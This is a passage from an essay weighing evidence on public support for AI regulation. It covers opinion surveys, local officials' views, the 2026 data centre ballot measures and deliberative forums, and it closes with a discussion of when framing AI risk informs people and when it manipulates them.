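Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for both kinds of policy. This gives some reason to think a pessimist frame could increase support for strict rules by making AI seem more dangerous. But the survey measured everything once, so it can't show that perceived risk causes the support. Someone who already wants AI banned may call it risky for that reason. Bullock and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey's focus on AI's risks may have influenced people's answers.

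The reported link between trust in government and support for regulation appears only when comparing people with similar trust in companies and AI. Without that adjustment, trust in government had almost no connection with support, and on the one question that asked about trust directly, people who trusted government more were less keen on a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28). People who trust one institution tend to trust the others, and those who trust AI companies see less need to restrain them.

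### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Support for regulation also grew among elected officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

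Respondents' fears did not translate directly into support for policies. Across both surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, but more opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition. Just over half said they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years, but by 2026 many local governments were arguing over data centres.

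These officials could claim an electoral mandate, which no poll can give, but they had much less basis for claiming that their rules would work.

### Do people mean what they tell pollsters?

The most basic objection to governing by poll is that many answers are non-attitudes. Lundgren and Tallberg's data give this some support. About 39% of their participants failed an attention check, although it was hard because the instruction was buried in a paragraph about news sources. Participants also chose the proposal on the left 56% of the time, whatever it contained. That gave it an advantage of nearly 12 points, almost as large as the advantage of safety over innovation.

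Random placement stops this habit from biasing the results, but a screen's layout would not have swayed people with firm views on AI rules so much. Still, random answers could not have produced a preference for safety that held in all three fields. If everyone who failed the check had chosen at random, safety would have won about 68% of the time among those who passed, compared with 61% overall. But the preference was only slightly stronger among people who passed, so most of those who failed must have read the proposals.

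Bullock and colleagues provide another check because they asked people to rate statements both for and against regulation. Agreement with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI averaged 4.90 out of 7. Consistent answers would have averaged 3.10 on the statement opposing such regulation, but the actual average was 3.40, so some people evidently agreed with both. Correcting for this makes only a small difference, and the answers still lean toward regulation. People seem to have a real general preference for caution, but many have only weak views about who should write the rules or how.

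Advocates commission some of the polls, and one-sided wording can inflate support, as it probably did for the pause in 2023. But university researchers with no bill to promote have found the same general preference. The AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, also designed and ran a poll jointly with an economist who opposed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models (*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*). Among the 1,018 likely California voters surveyed in September 2024, supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to 1, making them about 71% of those who took a side. Governor Newsom was still entitled to veto the bill, because a governor is responsible for whether a law works as well as whether it is popular.

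### What people would give up

Support for a rule may shrink when people learn what they would have to give up for it. Respondents give up nothing by endorsing regulation in general terms, and Bullock and colleagues' results suggest that people weren't thinking much about trade-offs. Bans received almost as much support on average as a slowdown (4.71 versus 4.79 out of 7), although a ban would mean giving up much more. Some respondents may have thought the danger great enough to justify either.

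The question that asked people to choose between safety and innovation comes closer to mentioning a drawback of regulation. A majority, 61%, chose safety, but most polls find larger majorities for regulation in general. The AI Policy Institute's joint poll mentioned a more specific drawback. It asked whether California should regulate AI if Congress did nothing, or leave it to Washington to avoid a confusing patchwork of laws that deters innovation. Respondents favored California by 47% to 34%. Among those who took a side, 58% chose California, compared with 71% who supported the bill itself. The two questions also differed in other ways, so the gap is only weak evidence that mentioning the drawback reduced support. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, majorities in both parties still backed regulation after considering the argument that it could harm innovation.

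Local officials were more selective about expensive policies. Hatz and colleagues found that 80% thought stricter data privacy rules would benefit the country. Only 24% thought the same of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), and 58% disagreed. Many of the officials probably disliked unconditional payments on principle and not just because of the cost, since 76% favoured retraining workers, which is also expensive.

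The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 Americans about having a data centre built in their area, and is the only one of these studies to put a price on respondents' own positions. Those who did not support a data centre said how large a one-time tax rebate for every local resident would change their minds. The median was $10,000, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. These answers suggest that people valued their objection highly, but respondents lose nothing by naming a high price in a survey, and people usually demand more to accept a nuisance than they would pay to prevent one.

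None of these questions requires people to weigh safety against higher prices or delays. A better test would describe one rule, such as independent testing of powerful models, and tell randomly assigned groups that it would add $2, $10 or $40 a month to the price of the AI services they use, or delay a new medical tool by a year. If support fell steeply as the price rose, lawmakers would know that the majority might not last once the rule raised prices.

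### Rules from governments people distrust

Public distrust of those who would govern AI looks like a serious problem for the case for regulation. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, Americans rated their trust in governments as part of the AI ecosystem at 3.09 out of 7, slightly below the 3.42 they gave companies. By autumn 2026, many Americans trusted neither party on AI, and about three-quarters had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

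Yet people who distrust government don't seem to want less AI regulation. They can doubt the government's competence and still want laws. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and support for regulating AI.

Distrust may affect which rules people will accept. Someone who expects officials to favour companies has little reason to welcome a licence that officials grant in private, but might accept independent testers who publish their results. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, a large majority supported independent safety standards, which fits this reading. If this reading is right, distrust makes a fair and open process more important.

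### What voters decided about data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided with limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that favoured development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

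Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters overall rejected data centre development. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives.

These votes are much stronger grounds for a rule than polls are. All but nine of the measures were binding. Voters had weeks to hear both sides, and they risked giving up jobs and tax revenue. But the places that voted were not a random sample of the country. Just over half the measures were in Ohio, and residents had often forced a vote because they already opposed a project.

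The results are much weaker evidence about fear of AI. In a March 2026 poll reported in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% opposed a local data centre, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear power plant. In a second survey, half of opponents gave the use of resources such as water and energy as a reason, about a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other economic costs. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026) reports that the researcher Andy Masley reached a similar conclusion from a review of polls.

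The University of Virginia survey gives mixed evidence on whether concern about AI drives opposition to data centres. Opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". But when the researchers listed five possible influences, including AI development, nearly 80% of opponents said that all five had affected their judgement. People may have left AI out of their own explanations because the water supply came to mind first, or they may have just ticked every item on the list. Either way, people could have voted for a data centre because the town needed jobs, or against one because of the noise, whatever they thought of AI.

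A town's ban also does little about the risks of AI, since the company can build elsewhere and train the same model. The votes have more to do with who gets to decide. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists local control among voters' concerns, alongside electricity costs and the rapid expansion of AI. In Grove City, Ohio, voters gave themselves the final say over any development that exceeds set limits on land, power or water, such as 50 acres or 20 megawatts. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, did the same for projects costing more than $450 million at one site. In both places, voters demanded a fairer process, whatever they thought of the technology.

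### What people think after discussing AI

In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a random sample of people and ask their opinions. The participants then study arguments on different sides, discuss them in small groups and answer the same questions again. As in a competitive framing experiment, they see opposing arguments, but they also have time to think and reply. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it were better informed, which an ordinary poll can't measure.

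The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that participants in Meta's Community Forum on AI changed some of their opinions substantially, which suggests that people's first answers to pollsters are not always what they would say after some thought. Participants also rated the event at 8 out of 10 or more in every country that took part, but people may well rate such an event highly without having learned much.

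Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute describes another forum, on AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Participants liked the idea of agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. In discussion, they were open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. A yes-or-no poll question about letting AI manage people's money would probably record only the wariness. A regulator would learn more from hearing which safeguards people want, because those could become rules.

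The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI law in October 2025. The law covers algorithms that make or inform decisions about people, but it doesn't cover chatbots. The organisers compared participants with control groups, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. The samples are too small to measure public support precisely, with a margin of error of about 7 points for the national group and 14 for the Coloradans.

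Organisers also have considerable power over the result because they choose the subject, the experts and the briefing. Meta chose to hold a forum on AI, but a company is unlikely to ask the public whether it should stop building its main product. Citizens' assemblies, whose members write their own recommendations, leave more room for answers the organisers didn't expect.

Even a well-run deliberation can't authorise a law on behalf of people who didn't take part. After days of discussion, the participants no longer think like the wider public, and a voter who distrusts experts may see no reason to defer to 200 strangers who have spent a weekend with those experts. Organisers can publish the participants' reasons for others to judge, and a legislature can then hold an ordinary vote.

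### Informing people or manipulating them

No article can cover every benefit and danger of AI, so anyone who writes about it has to choose a frame, and leaving things out can't be wrong in itself. A frame informs people when it draws their attention to something true that matters to the decision, but manipulates them when it bypasses their judgement, for instance by giving them a false belief or hiding a purpose they would object to.

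A true statement can still mislead. Brodeur and colleagues' comparison with Ireland's electricity use was hypothetical, so a reader who took it as a forecast would have been misled. The FrameWorks Institute's explanation that AI isn't conscious seemed to calm people who feared a takeover, but it didn't address the danger itself. A company that knew this and used the explanation to quiet such fears would be manipulating its audience, even though the explanation is true.

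Frightening people isn't manipulative if the message is honest about how likely the danger is, because fear is a reasonable response to real danger. A campaigner who puts the chance of extinction at 5% misleads an audience by telling them that AI will kill them. Saying "one in twenty" and explaining the estimate would be honest, even if it left the audience just as frightened. An executive who privately thinks a cure for cancer is only possible also misleads people by publicly promising one.

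Campaigners often stress different things to different audiences, such as water use to Democrats and moral values to Republicans. This is acceptable if they would be willing to give both speeches to both audiences together. A campaigner who tells one audience that a bill will stop data centres and tells another that it will not could not do this, because the two claims contradict each other.

Deliberation is another way to test a frame. If a message changes people's minds and the change lasts through a good counterargument and a day of discussion, the message probably gave them a reason for their new view. The test can fail because people forget true things and a group may include nobody who can spot a lie. A campaign group or company could still use it before spending millions on a message.

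Manipulation also damages the legitimacy that campaigners hope to win. If people support a law only because someone deceived them, its popularity is poor evidence that it gives them what they want, and they have good reason to withdraw their support when they find out. Polls with leading questions do similar damage by misleading the lawmakers who read them.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes campaigning on jobs and children, partly to reduce the risk of extinction. This strategy is a hard case for legitimacy. The paper treats the harms to jobs and children as real and explains its reasoning publicly, so the strategy is not hidden, but few parents who see the campaign will have read the paper. A parent who supports a chatbot law to protect a child has no complaint if the law does that. But if the campaigners gave up the child protections in exchange for rules on the most powerful models,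 they would have used that parent for a different goal.
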